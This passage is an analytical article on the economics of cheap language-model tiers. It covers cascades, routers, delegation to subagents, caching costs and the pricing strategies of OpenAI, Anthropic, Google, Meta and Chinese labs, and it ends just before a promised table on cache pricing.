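GPT-6 Luna costs a twentieth as much per token as the mid-tier GPT-6.1 Sol. If a second Luna call checks each answer and every call uses about the same number of tokens, the cascade saves money if more than 10% of Luna's answers pass the check.

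Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma (2026), in *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction*, tested Luna and Sol together on 1,319 school maths problems. Luna answered each problem, a separate call to Luna rated the answer from 0 to 100, and Sol took over when the rating was low. The cascade got 97.95% of the problems right and cost 46% as much as Sol alone, which got 97.88% right. Without the rating calls, the cost would have been 37% of Sol's.

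The figures imply that Sol handled about a quarter of the problems. These were harder than average, and Sol got only 94% of them right. The large model's accuracy on all problems therefore overstates how well a buyer can expect it to do on the ones left to it.

The formula covers only cost, but an answer can pass a check and still be wrong. Elbakoury and colleagues give the example of a model that copies figures from invoices. A program can easily check that the date is valid and the total is a number, but an invented account number would pass.

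Mistakes can cost more than the cascade saves. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that a large Qwen model on its own generally beat a cascade once an error cost the buyer more than $0.10. At current prices, a request with 500 input and 300 output tokens costs about 0.4 cents less on Luna than on Sol. If each mistake costs $1, one extra mistake per 260 requests cancels the saving.

A cascade can also be more accurate than either model alone, because a small model sometimes gets right what a large one gets wrong. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) found that two-model cascades raised average accuracy by 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points over choosing a single model. The gain from adding more models depended on how well the confidence score separated right answers from wrong ones.

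### Choosing a model in advance

A router avoids paying twice for hard requests, but it has to judge the difficulty before seeing an answer. If it sends a share φ of requests to the large model, and the large model costs ρ times as much per request, the bill falls to

φ + (1 − φ) / ρ

of what the large model alone would cost. With a price ratio of 25 and 5% of requests going to the large model, the bill falls by 91%. But hard requests are often long. Elbakoury and colleagues calculate that if 2% of requests need the large model and each is 100 times as long as the others, the saving falls from 94% to 32%.

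The router also has to identify which requests are hard. Suppose the small model gets 90% right, the large one gets 99% right, and the buyer needs 98%. A router that can't distinguish hard requests from easy ones has to send 89% of them to the large model, which saves only about a tenth of the cost of sending it everything.

Real routers often have this problem. Elbakoury and colleagues trained one and tested it on 2,500 new questions. It got 96.28% right, while choosing models at random at the same cost got 96.32%. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) compared routing methods using 33 models and 21 datasets. Most methods performed about equally well, and several recent ones, including widely used commercial routers, did not reliably beat a simple baseline.

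*LLMRouter* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Learned routers beat always calling the largest model, because smaller models solved many of the requests that the largest one failed. No router was best at every balance of cost and quality. If much of the benefit comes from models having different strengths, a router should gain more from choosing among models from several labs than between two sizes of one lab's model.

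### A delegation example

Suppose a programming job takes 10 million input tokens and 1 million output tokens. It costs $60 with Claude Opus 5.5, which is priced at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. If Opus delegates 80% of the tokens to Haiku 5.5, at $0.10/$0.50, the job costs $12 for Opus and $1.20 for Haiku, or about $13 in total. If Opus has to redo a fifth of the delegated work, that adds $9.60, bringing the total to about $23.

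Caching reduces the saving, because most of an agent's input at each step is text it has already sent. The right-hand column below assumes that 90% of input comes from the cache, at $0.20 per million tokens on Opus and $0.01 on Haiku, except when Opus redoes work and has to process all the input uncached.

| | No caching | 90% of input cached |
|---|---|---|
| Opus does everything | $60.00 | $25.80 |
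| Haiku does 80% | $13.20 | $5.70 |
| Opus redoes a fifth of Haiku's work | $22.80 | $15.30 |

Delegating also creates work. Suppose Opus delegates 100 subtasks over 100 steps, with a 200-token brief and a 500-token report for each. Writing the briefs and reading the reports costs 60 cents, and re-reading them at every later step costs another 70 cents. If a fifth of the work has to be redone, the job costs $16.60. Delegation then saves 36%, compared with 62% in the version without caching.

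Handing a cheap model the whole conversation instead of a short brief can cost more than it saves. A cache holds the results of one model's calculations, so a different model, even one from the same lab, can't use it and has to read the text fresh. For an 80,000-token conversation, reading the cache with Opus costs 1.6 cents, and reading the text fresh with Haiku 5.5 costs 0.8 cents. With Haiku 4.5, at $1 per million tokens, it would have cost 8 cents. At 150,000 tokens, Anthropic's surcharge on long prompts raises the cost with Haiku 5.5 to 7.5 cents, compared with 3 cents for Opus. At OpenAI, fresh input on Luna costs the same as cached input on Sol, so moving one step to Luna saves money only on the output.

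Even so, keeping text away from the large model saves a lot of money in long sessions. Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses*, found that cache reads made up as much as 73% of the cost of such sessions. In their benchmark runs, agents later used only 27% of the text their tools returned. A subagent can read all of that text and pass the large model only the few lines it needs.

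### What delegation saved in tests

In *Delegent*, Gu and Lin (2026) measured the saving against a large model that already used caching. They modified the set-up of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, so that GPT-6.1 Sol led each job and a small open-weight model ran the subagents. They gave Sol a short instruction to delegate searching and testing but write the code itself. The table shows the results on 50 long programming tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark. The costs include only Sol's charges.

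| Lead and subagents | Instruction | Tasks solved | Sol's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sol and Sol | No | 29 | 100% |
| Sol and Sol | Yes | 34 | 60% |
| Sol and Qwen, 27 billion parameters | No | 28 | 55% |
| Sol and Qwen, 27 billion parameters | Yes | 29 | 33% |
| Sol and MiniCPM, 2 billion parameters | No | 22 | 51% |
| Sol and MiniCPM, 2 billion parameters | Yes | 30 | 34% |

Paying a host to run the Qwen model raises the 33% to 38%. The instruction alone saved more than changing the model did, because it stopped Sol from using steps on task lists and repeated test runs. It also made the smallest model, MiniCPM, usable. MiniCPM solved none of 30 DeepSWE tasks on its own, but it could find a file or run a test for Sol.

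With only 50 tasks, a difference of a few tasks could be chance, so the table can't rule out a small loss of quality. A larger test on 694 search questions gave a similar result. Sol answered 663 correctly with or without Qwen's help, and with that help its cost fell to 41% of the original.

The saving depended on the task and the lead model. On tasks that needed fewer than 25 calls, Sol's cost fell only to about 60%, and on 11% of them it rose. When Opus 5.5 led, its cost fell only to 69%, because Opus plans before it acts and does less of the routine work itself. Delegating to Qwen also increased the median time for a DeepSWE task from 25 minutes to 38.

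In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) used delegation to improve results rather than cut costs. Their agents had to rebuild 200 programs from working copies whose code they couldn't see. A team of only GPT-5.6 Sol agents beat a single Sol but cost three to seven times as much. When Luna workers replaced the Sol workers and only planned, the team achieved 47.5% of that gain for 13.9% of the extra cost. When Luna workers wrote the code, the team did worse than a single Sol.

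OpenAI recommends nearly the opposite, with Sol planning and Luna making the changes and running the tests. The disagreement is partly about what counts as planning, because the Luna "planners" mostly explored the program and reported what it did, and Sol still wrote the code. OpenAI also limits its advice to "well-specified changes". Samway and colleagues likewise found that delegating the writing of code worked best on a smaller benchmark that gave the agents an outline of the code. A cheap model seems to be a safe choice for gathering facts, but for writing code only when somebody has already settled the design.

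### Should small models be the default?

In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, an Nvidia position paper, Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues (2025) argue that agents should use small models by default and call a large one sparingly. They reason that agents mostly repeat a few narrow tasks, and that a small model trained for those tasks does them well enough and costs much less to run. They estimate that small models could handle 40% to 70% of the calls in three open-source agents. They call a model small if it can run on a consumer device, which in 2025 mostly meant under 10 billion parameters.

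The authors based these estimates on their judgement of what each agent does, not on tests. But Gu and Lin's results fit the estimates surprisingly well. In their programming tests with Qwen, the small model made 64% to 72% of the calls.

Belcak and colleagues answer several objections, including that a large model will always understand language better than a small one of the same generation, however narrow the task. They reply that a developer can train a small model for its one task, and that agents break hard problems into easy parts. MiniCPM's results support the second point.

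Another objection is that a company running its own specialised models can't keep its chips as busy as a big provider can. The authors accept that this is unsettled, and price cuts have since strengthened the objection. Renting an H100 at $2 an hour costs about $1,460 a month, enough to buy 2.9 billion output tokens from Luna. A company whose specialist model is busy only part of the day will struggle to get that many tokens from the chip.

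The weakest part of the argument is the claim that small models should be in charge. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey that agrees with Belcak and colleagues, treats the large model as a fallback for the hardest cases. But small models are poor at deciding what to delegate. When *The Harness Effect* (2026) scored models on their use of subagents, the two strongest scored about 0.85 and those in the fast tier scored 0.42 to 0.45. In Samway and colleagues' tests, the mid-sized GPT-5.6 Terra leading a team of Lunas still did 10% worse than Sol alone. The evidence favours putting a large model in charge, with small ones handling most of the model calls.

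### Must both models come from the same lab?

In Gu and Lin's main tests, Anthropic's Claude Code ran OpenAI's Sol as the lead and models from Alibaba or another Chinese developer as subagents. Gu and Lin didn't have to alter Claude Code, because a small relay program received its requests in Anthropic's format and passed each one to the right model. The lead and the subagents exchanged only plain text. Sol's briefs averaged 45 words, and the subagents were told to keep their reports to 150 words or fewer. Because the models exchange so little, there is not much a lab could change to make its own models incompatible with another lab's.

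Labs have features that work only on their own platforms. OpenAI's *The builder’s guide to GPT‑5.6* (2026) describes an interface that coordinates several agents, keeps a model's reasoning between steps and compresses long conversations, and says OpenAI trained the models to use these features. On a set of puzzle games, keeping the reasoning and compressing the history raised Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3%. That is a good reason to run Sol through OpenAI, but it doesn't show that Luna works better under Sol than an equally capable model from another lab would.

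For ordinary programming, the lab's own software may matter less than this suggests. In a test of 100 tasks, Park and colleagues found that recent models did about as well with a simple program and a single tool as with Claude Code or OpenAI's rival agent, Codex, which could cost twice as much.

Buying through a cloud hardly ties a company to one lab, since Amazon's cloud sells both Claude and GPT models. Subscriptions tie individual developers more tightly. Someone who pays a monthly fee for Codex can use Luna within the plan but has to pay separately for an outside model. A developer who owns a suitable graphics card, however, has an incentive to run an outside model on it, since that work doesn't use up the plan's allowance.

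Defaults are probably the strongest tie, but they haven't consistently favoured the labs' cheap models. In October 2025, Willison quoted Claude Code's product manager as saying that Haiku 4.5 powered Explore, the subagent that searches a developer's files. In July 2026, Anthropic moved Explore to the main session's model, capped at Opus (Anthropic, 2026). Custom subagents also use the main session's model unless the developer chooses another, according to Anthropic's current documentation. Anthropic gave no reason for the change to Explore, but it may have found that the time the large model wastes on a wrong search result costs more than a cheap search saves.

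Codex has let developers assign a model to each subagent since March 2026 (Willison, 2026, *Use subagents and custom agents in Codex*). But a user complained on OpenAI's forum, in *Custom subagent creation in codex*, that the desktop app seemed to offer only GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra for subagents, and not Luna.

There seems to be no survey of how often developers mix models from different labs. Forum complaints show that some developers at least try to use a cheaper subagent. In *Subagent not using my designated one*, a user of the coding tool Cursor had picked GPT-5.4 Mini to search files for GPT-5.5, but found that Cursor used GPT-5.5 for both. Both models are from OpenAI, although Cursor also offers models from other labs. Delegation is common. In *APEX-Accounting* (2026), a test of accounting work, Claude Fable 5 started subagents in 89% of runs. But if most developers keep the default settings,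 much of the delegated work never goes to a cheap model from any lab.

A small model working under a larger one brings in very little revenue. On an average DeepSWE task, delegating to Qwen cut the bill for Sol from $2.11 to $0.70, while Qwen's work cost about 10 cents at a host's prices. If OpenAI had supplied the small model at that price, it would have recovered 7 cents of each dollar of Sol revenue lost to delegation. To make up the rest, buyers would have to respond to the lower costs by giving Sol about three times as much work.

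Qwen also makes Sol cheaper to use, and OpenAI can benefit from the extra demand for Sol without having a cheap model of its own. But software built to mix models also makes the lead model easy to replace, which is a danger for OpenAI. Gu and Lin replaced Sol with Opus as the lead model, and the same subagents worked with it.

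## What have the labs done with their cheap tiers?

Anthropic now recommends Haiku 5.5 as a subagent for its larger models, but for almost a year before that, the cheapest model it offered was old and expensive. OpenAI gave away one small model and later cut the price of another by 80%. Meta gives away a model that takes two workstations to run. All three companies face the same cheap rivals, so their approaches probably differ because of what else they sell.

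### Anthropic's year between Haikus

When Anthropic launched Haiku 4.5 on 15 October 2025, it compared the model with its own Sonnet 4, the mid-tier model released five months earlier. Haiku 4.5 was about as good at programming, at a third of the price. Anthropic offered it as a direct replacement for Sonnet 4 and recommended it for chat assistants and customer service. It also suggested that Sonnet 4.5 could plan a job and direct several Haiku 4.5 subagents. This was a year before the low price was introduced.

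The comparison with Sonnet 4 became outdated. Epoch AI's *Claude Haiku 4.5* ranks Haiku 16th of the 144 models tracked at its release and 109th of 240 later. Haiku fell 93 places while the list grew by 96, so nearly all the added models must have scored higher. In the same period, Anthropic released at least three new versions of Opus and, in June 2026, Fable 5, which costs twice as much as Opus.

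Anthropic hasn't explained why it went so long without updating Haiku, so any explanation is inference. It may have been protecting Sonnet's sales. A lab without close rivals can earn more by keeping its cheap model unattractive to demanding buyers, and letting the model age works as well as deliberately weakening it. But this only works while those buyers have no good alternative. From April 2026, DeepSeek's V4 Flash cost about a seventh as much as Haiku 4.5 for input and an eighteenth as much for output, yet Anthropic waited almost six more months to update Haiku.

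A shortage of chips would explain the wait better. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion and expects it to need more. A lab in that position has little reason to attract billions of cheap requests if it can sell the same chip time to Opus customers at a higher profit.

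Anthropic's managers may also have had higher priorities than small models. In June, Penn of Anthropic told CNBC that "you just get a higher ROI by having more intelligent models", because they need fewer attempts to finish a job, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5*. Mowshowitz describes the core business plan in the prospectus as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and notes Anthropic's claim that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Although neither statement is about small models, both suggest that a lab with limited research time and chips would devote them to its most capable models.

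Meanwhile, customers were complaining about cost. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reported in June that one company had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a single month. Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, told Axios that the risk of businesses moving to cheaper models was "existential and, frankly, escalating".

### Why Anthropic matched Luna's price

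Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September and Haiku 5.5 on 7 October. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic Haiku 5.5 costs 90% less than 4.5*, reports that Anthropic promised the two smaller models when it released Opus. OpenAI also released GPT-6 Luna on 22 September. Anthropic therefore had Haiku 5.5 well under way before Luna's price was public, so Luna could have influenced the price of Haiku 5.5 but not the decision to make it.

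Anthropic's own test results make the price harder to understand. The table shows four of the tests, with Sonnet 5.5 for comparison.

| Test | Haiku 4.5 | GPT-6 Luna | Haiku 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.1, using a computer | 15.7% | 48.9% | 72.4% | 83.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, command-line work | 0.0% | 16.4% | 39.2% | 70.6% |
| FrontierCode 1.1, programming | not reported | 42.4% | 46.4% | 52.1% |
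| Chartography, visual reasoning | 6.4% | 29.1% | 46.4% | 61.6% |

Haiku 5.5 beat Luna on all six tests for which Anthropic gave both models' scores. Anthropic chose the tests, so Haiku's lead may be smaller on other work. But if the lead is real, then according to the theory of quality competition, Anthropic could have charged more than OpenAI and kept many of its customers. It matched OpenAI's price instead, which suggests that it wanted the extra volume more than the margin, or doubted that buyers of small models would pay more for a better one.

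Haiku 5.5 also comes close enough to Sonnet on some tasks to take sales from it. On FrontierCode, the gap is under six points. On the day it released Haiku, Anthropic halved the price of cache reads on Sonnet 5.5, to $0.10 per million tokens. Anthropic didn't connect the two decisions, but Mussa and Rosen's analysis predicts such a cut, because a seller that improves its cheap product has to make the next one up a better deal or customers will trade down.

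Haiku 5.5 accepts prompts of up to a million tokens, according to Anthropic's documentation, so no technical limit stops customers from using it instead of Sonnet for long prompts. The surcharge on long prompts probably protects Sonnet's sales too.

The same day, Anthropic also began giving subscribers to its Max plans monthly API credits worth as much as their subscription, which Willison calls "really generous". A hundred dollars of credit buys 200 million output tokens from Haiku 5.5, or 5 million from Opus 5.5. The credits expire at the end of the month, so subscribers have a reason to start building software on Claude right away. Developers who do so have more to lose by switching to another lab, which may be worth more to Anthropic than the tokens cost it.

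### OpenAI gives away one model and discounts another

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss in two sizes, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and resell them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written in January, eleven days after DeepSeek released R1, that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" over open models. The company said gpt-oss would help smaller organisations and poorer countries that couldn't afford its hosted models, and that it wanted more of the world to build on American AI.

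Releasing gpt-oss cost OpenAI little. The larger version only matched GPT-5 Nano, so it competed with the model that earned OpenAI the least per token. It competed much more directly with the DeepSeek and Alibaba models that hosting providers and companies would otherwise have run. This fits Habibi's theory, which predicts that labs will openly release the models with the smallest lead over existing open ones. OpenAI didn't say that it wanted to weaken its Chinese rivals, though its wish to see people build on American models comes close to saying so.

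OpenAI said it cut the price of Luna, a closed model, in July 2026 because of engineering savings and its mission to make AI abundant. Before the cut, the *Wall Street Journal* had reported that OpenAI was considering large price cuts to attract customers, according to Tech Brew's *Maybe you don’t need the brand name AI*. If that report was right, OpenAI was already looking to lower prices when it announced the savings. The Decoder's *OpenAI goes full China pricing mode with an 80 percent cut* also points to pressure from Microsoft, which owns part of OpenAI and resells its models but was promoting its own MAI models as a cheaper choice.

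Luna's first price was almost the same as Haiku 4.5's, so OpenAI seems to have looked at Anthropic's price for a small model, as Anthropic later looked at OpenAI's.

The July cut made Luna a fighting brand in Johnson and Myatt's sense, and the circumstances fit their predictions. Cheap rivals still couldn't match OpenAI's best product, although Moonshot's Kimi K3 had just come close. OpenAI also stayed at the low end while Chinese models improved quickly, as one would expect if bulk users and programmers form separate groups.

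OpenAI also reported that Luna beat Anthropic's flagship, Fable 5, on a test of professional work, at a cost per task nearly 99% lower. The comparison makes Fable 5 look bad, but it might also lead customers of OpenAI's own larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to ask whether they need to pay for it.

### Google uses its cheap models at home

Of the large labs, Google has come closest to leaving the cheap tier, at least as a seller of API access. It released two new Flash-Lite models while Anthropic's latest Haiku stayed the same, but it raised the price each time while other labs' prices fell. It has also left Flash-Lite out of the Gemini 4 generation so far. Google hasn't said whether a Gemini 4 Flash-Lite is coming, so the model may only be delayed.

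Cost is unlikely to be the reason. Google designs its own AI chips (TPUs), so it doesn't have to pay Nvidia's profit margin on them. But it has many other uses for those chips. In October 2025 Google said it was processing more than 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month across its products. The whole OpenRouter marketplace was then processing about 30 trillion, less than a fortieth as much. Two months later Google made Gemini 3 Flash the default model in its Gemini app and in the AI Mode of its search engine. Saving a few cents per million tokens in those products is worth far more to Google than winning developers from Luna.

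Google can also earn money when customers choose a rival's model, since someone who uses Haiku 5.5 on Google's cloud is still Google's customer. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes at least $269 billion for computing to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which resell Claude. According to *Edition 15* (Patience, 2026), Google's new Gemini agent for office work selects Gemini or Claude for each job based on quality and cost. Patience thinks separating the agent from the model was Google's more important decision, because the company that chooses the model for a business "owns the customer relationship".

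Google gives away Gemma for different reasons. The investor Bill Gurley argued in 2011 that Google never meant to profit from its Android phone operating system or Chrome browser, and gave them away so that no other company could stand between the public and its search engine, which made the money. Interconnects cites this argument when asking who could gain from open models, but concludes that AI doesn't work that way yet.

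Gurley's argument depended on software costing nothing for each extra user. That is true of Gemma, which users run on their own machines, but not of Flash-Lite, because Google pays for every token. This may be why Google can treat Gemma like Android and still charge more than its rivals for Flash-Lite.

Giving away small models also has a more practical benefit for Google. When it introduced Gemma 3n, a version small enough for phones, in 2025, it said the same design would power the next Gemini Nano, the model it builds into Android. Developers who experimented with the free model were therefore preparing apps for Google's phones.

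### Meta gives away the larger model

In October 2026 Meta released Muse Wonder, a closed model that Patience ranks with the frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Three days later it published the weights of Muse Spark Open. Patience says Meta "makes no money directly from either" because it has no cloud business and no sales force to sell to companies. He adds that the free model will be good enough for many of the buyers Meta would need for the paid one.

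Meta makes its money from advertising, so giving its models away doesn't undercut its main business. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, explained the policy in an open letter in July 2024, when Meta's free models were called Llama. He wrote that selling access to AI wasn't Meta's business, and that he didn't want Meta to depend on a competitor's closed system as it had depended on Apple's phones. If AI is an ingredient in Meta's products, Meta gains when AI suppliers have to charge less.

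This strategy is called commoditising a complement. Its weakness is that staying near the frontier is expensive, which may be why Meta kept its first Muse Spark models closed. Muse Spark Open also does little to lower the price of the cheapest models because, at its size, it competes with mid-tier models and flagships.

Companies' public positions on open weights mostly follow their interests. In July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of others signed a letter asking the US government not to restrict open weights, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs a model, and Microsoft and Google rent out computers. Anthropic sells only closed models and didn't sign. Amodei denied that he wanted to shield Anthropic from competition and said he had "never advocated" a ban. OpenAI is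 the exception, because it signed the letter but earns most of its money from closed models.

### How Chinese labs pay for free models

DeepSeek releases its models' weights and also sells the models through its own API, so it competes with any other host that runs them. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a Chinese interview in 2024 that DeepSeek priced its models a little above cost. In March 2025 the company published figures for one day of running V3 and R1. The chips cost $87,072 to rent, and the tokens would have brought in $562,027 if every user had paid R1's full price.

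That would leave 85 cents of each dollar after computing costs. DeepSeek explained that the real figure was much lower because V3 was cheaper, its app was free and it gave discounts at night. Even so, the figures show that DeepSeek's low prices didn't have to mean a loss. In August 2026 it also charged double in the busiest hours, which looked like the pricing of a company with a scarce product to sell. A lab that wanted only to hurt its rivals would have been less willing to do that.

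Alibaba sells cloud computing, and its free Qwen models give customers a reason to use its cloud. But customers can run them on other clouds too, and CoreWeave sells access to one of the models for much less. Alibaba keeps more control over the top of its range. When it introduced Qwen3-Max, then its largest model, in September 2025, it didn't release the weights. Interconnects reports that the future of the small Qwen models is uncertain because important staff have left.

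Zhipu, which now trades as Z.ai, earned about 85% of its revenue in the first half of 2025 from installing models on customers' own premises, according to its documents for a stock-market listing in Hong Kong. That business depends on customers having the weights, and free downloads let potential customers try the models before paying for installation. Zhipu has since added a subscription for programmers, as Moonshot has, and Interconnects reports high demand for both subscriptions.

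None of this amounts to a general retreat from open weights. Moonshot was the only seller of Kimi K3.1 Pro for twelve days, and it requires very large users to display the name of an earlier model. These terms are closer to a compromise, in which the company gets some income from selling the model first and some publicity from making it free. They would become a retreat if the exclusive period grew to several months, because most of the model's commercial value would be gone by the time others could sell it.

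### Free users usually get a better model

Anthropic made Haiku 4.5 available to free users from its first day, and The AI Track's *Anthropic Unveils Claude Haiku 4.5* interpreted this as a bet on winning the free tier. Haiku was not the default model on free plans, though, according to a correction in The Verge Today's *Anthropic small model haiku 4 5*. Free users of Claude can also select Haiku 5.5.

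OpenAI went further in July 2026. It gave free users of Codex and ChatGPT Work, its products for programming and office tasks, the mid-tier model GPT-5.6 Terra. Only customers on Plus and more expensive plans could choose Luna, whose list price was a tenth of Terra's.

This makes sense if the free tier is advertising. Someone who tries a product a few times will judge the company by the answers they get, and a lab can limit the expense by capping the number of requests. At July's list prices, a request with 2,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens costs 1 cent on Terra and 0.1 cents on Luna. A user who makes ten such requests a day uses $3 worth of Terra a month, and a cap of two a day reduces that to 60 cents. The cheaper model is more useful to paying customers who often reach their plan's limit. When OpenAI cut Luna's price, it also lowered the number of credits Luna uses, so the same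 subscription now buys more work.

Free users still cost the labs money. OpenAI began testing advertisements for its free users in the United States in early 2026. Rijo found no mention in Anthropic's prospectus of a plan to sell advertising, so Anthropic has to cover its free users from subscriptions and API sales. It therefore has more reason than OpenAI to move free users to a cheap model, in its case Haiku, if their numbers grow.

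OpenAI has combined these methods before. When it introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, free users got the full model until they reached a limit, and then GPT-5 mini. Users aren't charged for a small model used this way, but it keeps people in the app who would otherwise leave for a competitor's free product.

### Voice, phones and safety checks

Speed matters more than the price of a token in some products. A caller notices a two-second pause, even if the answer is excellent. Anthropic recommends Haiku 5.5 for voice agents, live support, assistants inside other apps, and filling in forms in a browser. Haiku 4.5 already made Anthropic's browser extension, Claude for Chrome, faster. A lab without a fast model would have to buy one from a rival for such products or make its users wait.

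Small models also handle supporting tasks. One use Anthropic lists for Haiku is compaction, which shortens a long conversation so that a larger model can continue it at lower cost. Microsoft has released a small router, Microsoft-Decision-1. Patience sees it as part of Microsoft's effort to lower its cost per answer and depend less on OpenAI.

A lab pays nothing to run a model on a phone, because the phone's owner supplies the chip and the electricity. Google has installed Gemini Nano on its Pixel phones since 2023. Apple put a model with about 3 billion parameters on its devices in 2024 and let other companies' apps use it for free a year later. Apple doesn't sell access to models by the token. A developer who needs a short summary in an iPhone app can now get one for free, so Luna can't compete on price. OpenAI and Anthropic have no phone operating system, so they can reach these users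 only through an app.

Safety classifiers may be the best reason for a frontier lab to keep working on small models. A classifier is a model that checks another model's inputs and outputs and blocks dangerous ones, such as instructions for making a nerve agent. It adds computing to every request, though nearly all requests are harmless. In early 2025, Anthropic tested classifiers that stopped most attempts to get around Claude's safety training but increased the computing needed by 23.7%.

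A cheaper small model makes the check much cheaper to run. Suppose Opus 5.5 reads 10,000 tokens and writes 1,000, which costs 6 cents at list price. A classifier with the same running costs as Haiku 5.5 could read all 11,000 tokens for 0.11 cents, less than 2% of that. Anthropic doesn't say which models it uses for this, so the example is hypothetical. OpenAI released open-weight classifiers based on gpt-oss in October 2025, and Meta had released one called Llama Guard two years earlier. Labs would need models of this kind even if they didn't sell cheap models to customers.

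A small model may itself need fewer of these checks. In October 2025, Anthropic judged that Haiku 4.5 could give only limited help to someone making a biological or chemical weapon, and released it under a less strict safety standard than Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.1. This small saving isn't visible in the price list, and it will probably disappear as the cheap tier becomes more capable.

### Where the money is

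Cheap tokens bring in little money. If Anthropic sold a quadrillion tokens of Haiku 5.5 in three months, with eight input tokens for each output token and no caching, it would earn $144 million. That volume is more than a third of what OpenRouter processes in three months at its November rate. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to Patience, so Haiku would account for less than 1% of it. PitchBook's *Anthropic is winning on value not price* (2026) argues that a price cut comes from either better economics or a subsidy. Anthropic could afford to subsidize Haiku, so the distinction hardly matters to its accounts.

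Haiku is therefore best understood as support for Anthropic's larger models. Anthropic needs it so that customers can use a cheap model to assist Opus, and so that they don't have to go to OpenAI for simple tasks such as tagging emails. Google's cheap models similarly support its search engine and phones. Even if the market price of small models fell to zero, neither company would have a strong reason to stop training them.

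OpenAI's strategy is harder to classify. Luna's 33 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in thirty days would have earned less than $5 million at the same mix of input and output, so that income doesn't explain why OpenAI cut the price twice. The cuts look like an attempt to keep developers from getting used to DeepSeek, and Anthropic then had to respond. Gpt-oss also put more pressure on rivals' prices than on OpenAI's own, though that may have been a welcome side effect rather than the purpose. Meta has the clearest interest in making other companies' models cheaper, and it is doing so in tiers well above the cheap one.

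DeepSeek comes closest to running the cheap tier as a business, and even its market is small. The two versions of V4.1 Flash processed 388 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in thirty days. If 90% were cache reads, 8% fresh input and 2% output, buyers paid about $10 million at off-peak prices, some of which may have gone to other hosts. DeepSeek probably earns more from its direct customers. Still, a company that relies on such prices needs enormous volume or very low costs, and it has no flagship business like Anthropic's to pay for the next model.

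## Has the price pressure reached mid-tier and flagship models?

Between June and September 2026, OpenAI cut the price of its mid-tier Sol line by 60% for input and 67% for output, and Anthropic cut Opus by 20%. Flagships kept their list price of $10/$50, but Anthropic more than halved the cost of using Fable for long-running agents by cutting the price of cache reads. Competition has reached every tier, though it has lowered prices least at the top. Whether the labs can afford this depends on how much usage rises when prices fall.

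### Prices from June to September

The table uses prices from Woolf and adds the cost of a hypothetical job in which an agent works for 100 steps. Each step adds to the conversation 1,500 tokens of search results or program output and 500 tokens written by the model. Because the agent resends the conversation at every step, the model reads 9.9 million tokens from its cache, along with 150,000 tokens of fresh input, and writes 50,000 tokens of output. The costs exclude any charge for writing to the cache.

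| Model | Date | Price | Cache reads | 100-step job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June | $5/$30 | $0.50 | $7.20 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 21 August | $4/$20 | $0.40 | $5.56 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 22 September | $2/$10 | $0.20 | $2.78 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 September | $2/$10 | $0.10 | $1.79 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | $5/$25 | $0.50 | $6.95 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | $4/$20 | $0.20 | $3.58 |
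| Claude Fable 5 | June | $10/$50 | $1.00 | $13.90 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September | $10/$50 | $0.25 | $6.48 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | $10/$50 | $1.00 | $13.90 |

OpenAI offered Sol's August price for only three months, but a month later the next Sol cost half as much. Anthropic had planned to raise Sonnet 5's launch price of $2/$10 but dropped the plan on 10 August. The labs would have had little reason to give up those increases if they had expected their customers to stay.

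Lower costs explain part of the Opus price cut. Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 needs less computing than Opus 5 and that the price reflects this. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol also came out on the same day, so neither lab could have set its price in response to the other's announcement. But both labs had other competitors. xAI had released Grok 4.7 the day before and promoted it as offering strong performance for its price. Mills says that advantage mostly disappeared within 24 hours.

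Flagship list prices rose, then held steady. OpenAI's flagship was Sol at $5/$30 in June and Astra at $10/$50 in September. Astra's three prices matched Fable 5's exactly, so OpenAI seems to have copied them. But Anthropic had cut Fable's cache price two days earlier, and the 100-step job cost more than twice as much on Astra as on Fable 5.1. OpenAI later narrowed the gap with GPT-6.2 Astra, on which a cached token costs a twentieth as much as a fresh one, down from a tenth on GPT-6 Astra. If fresh input still costs $10, the job now costs $8.95.

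Google is competing on price at this level too, with Gemini 4 Neon, which it presents as frontier-level intelligence at a lower cost. OpenAI's Astra also faces competition from the company's own GPT-6.1 Sol. Woolf, who was disappointed by GPT-6 Sol, used both Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol and found them comparable. If he is right, Astra's customers could get similar work for an eighth of the price less than four weeks after Astra came out. OpenAI presumably accepted this because it would otherwise have lost those customers to Opus 5.5.

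### Why a cache cut matters so much to agents

If each step adds *d* tokens to the conversation, an agent that works for *n* steps makes the model read

*d* × *n*(*n* − 1) / 2

tokens from cache. Doubling the number of steps doubles the fresh input and the output but roughly quadruples the cache reads. The longer the job, the more of the bill depends on the cache price. The next table applies this to Fable, whose other prices didn't change.

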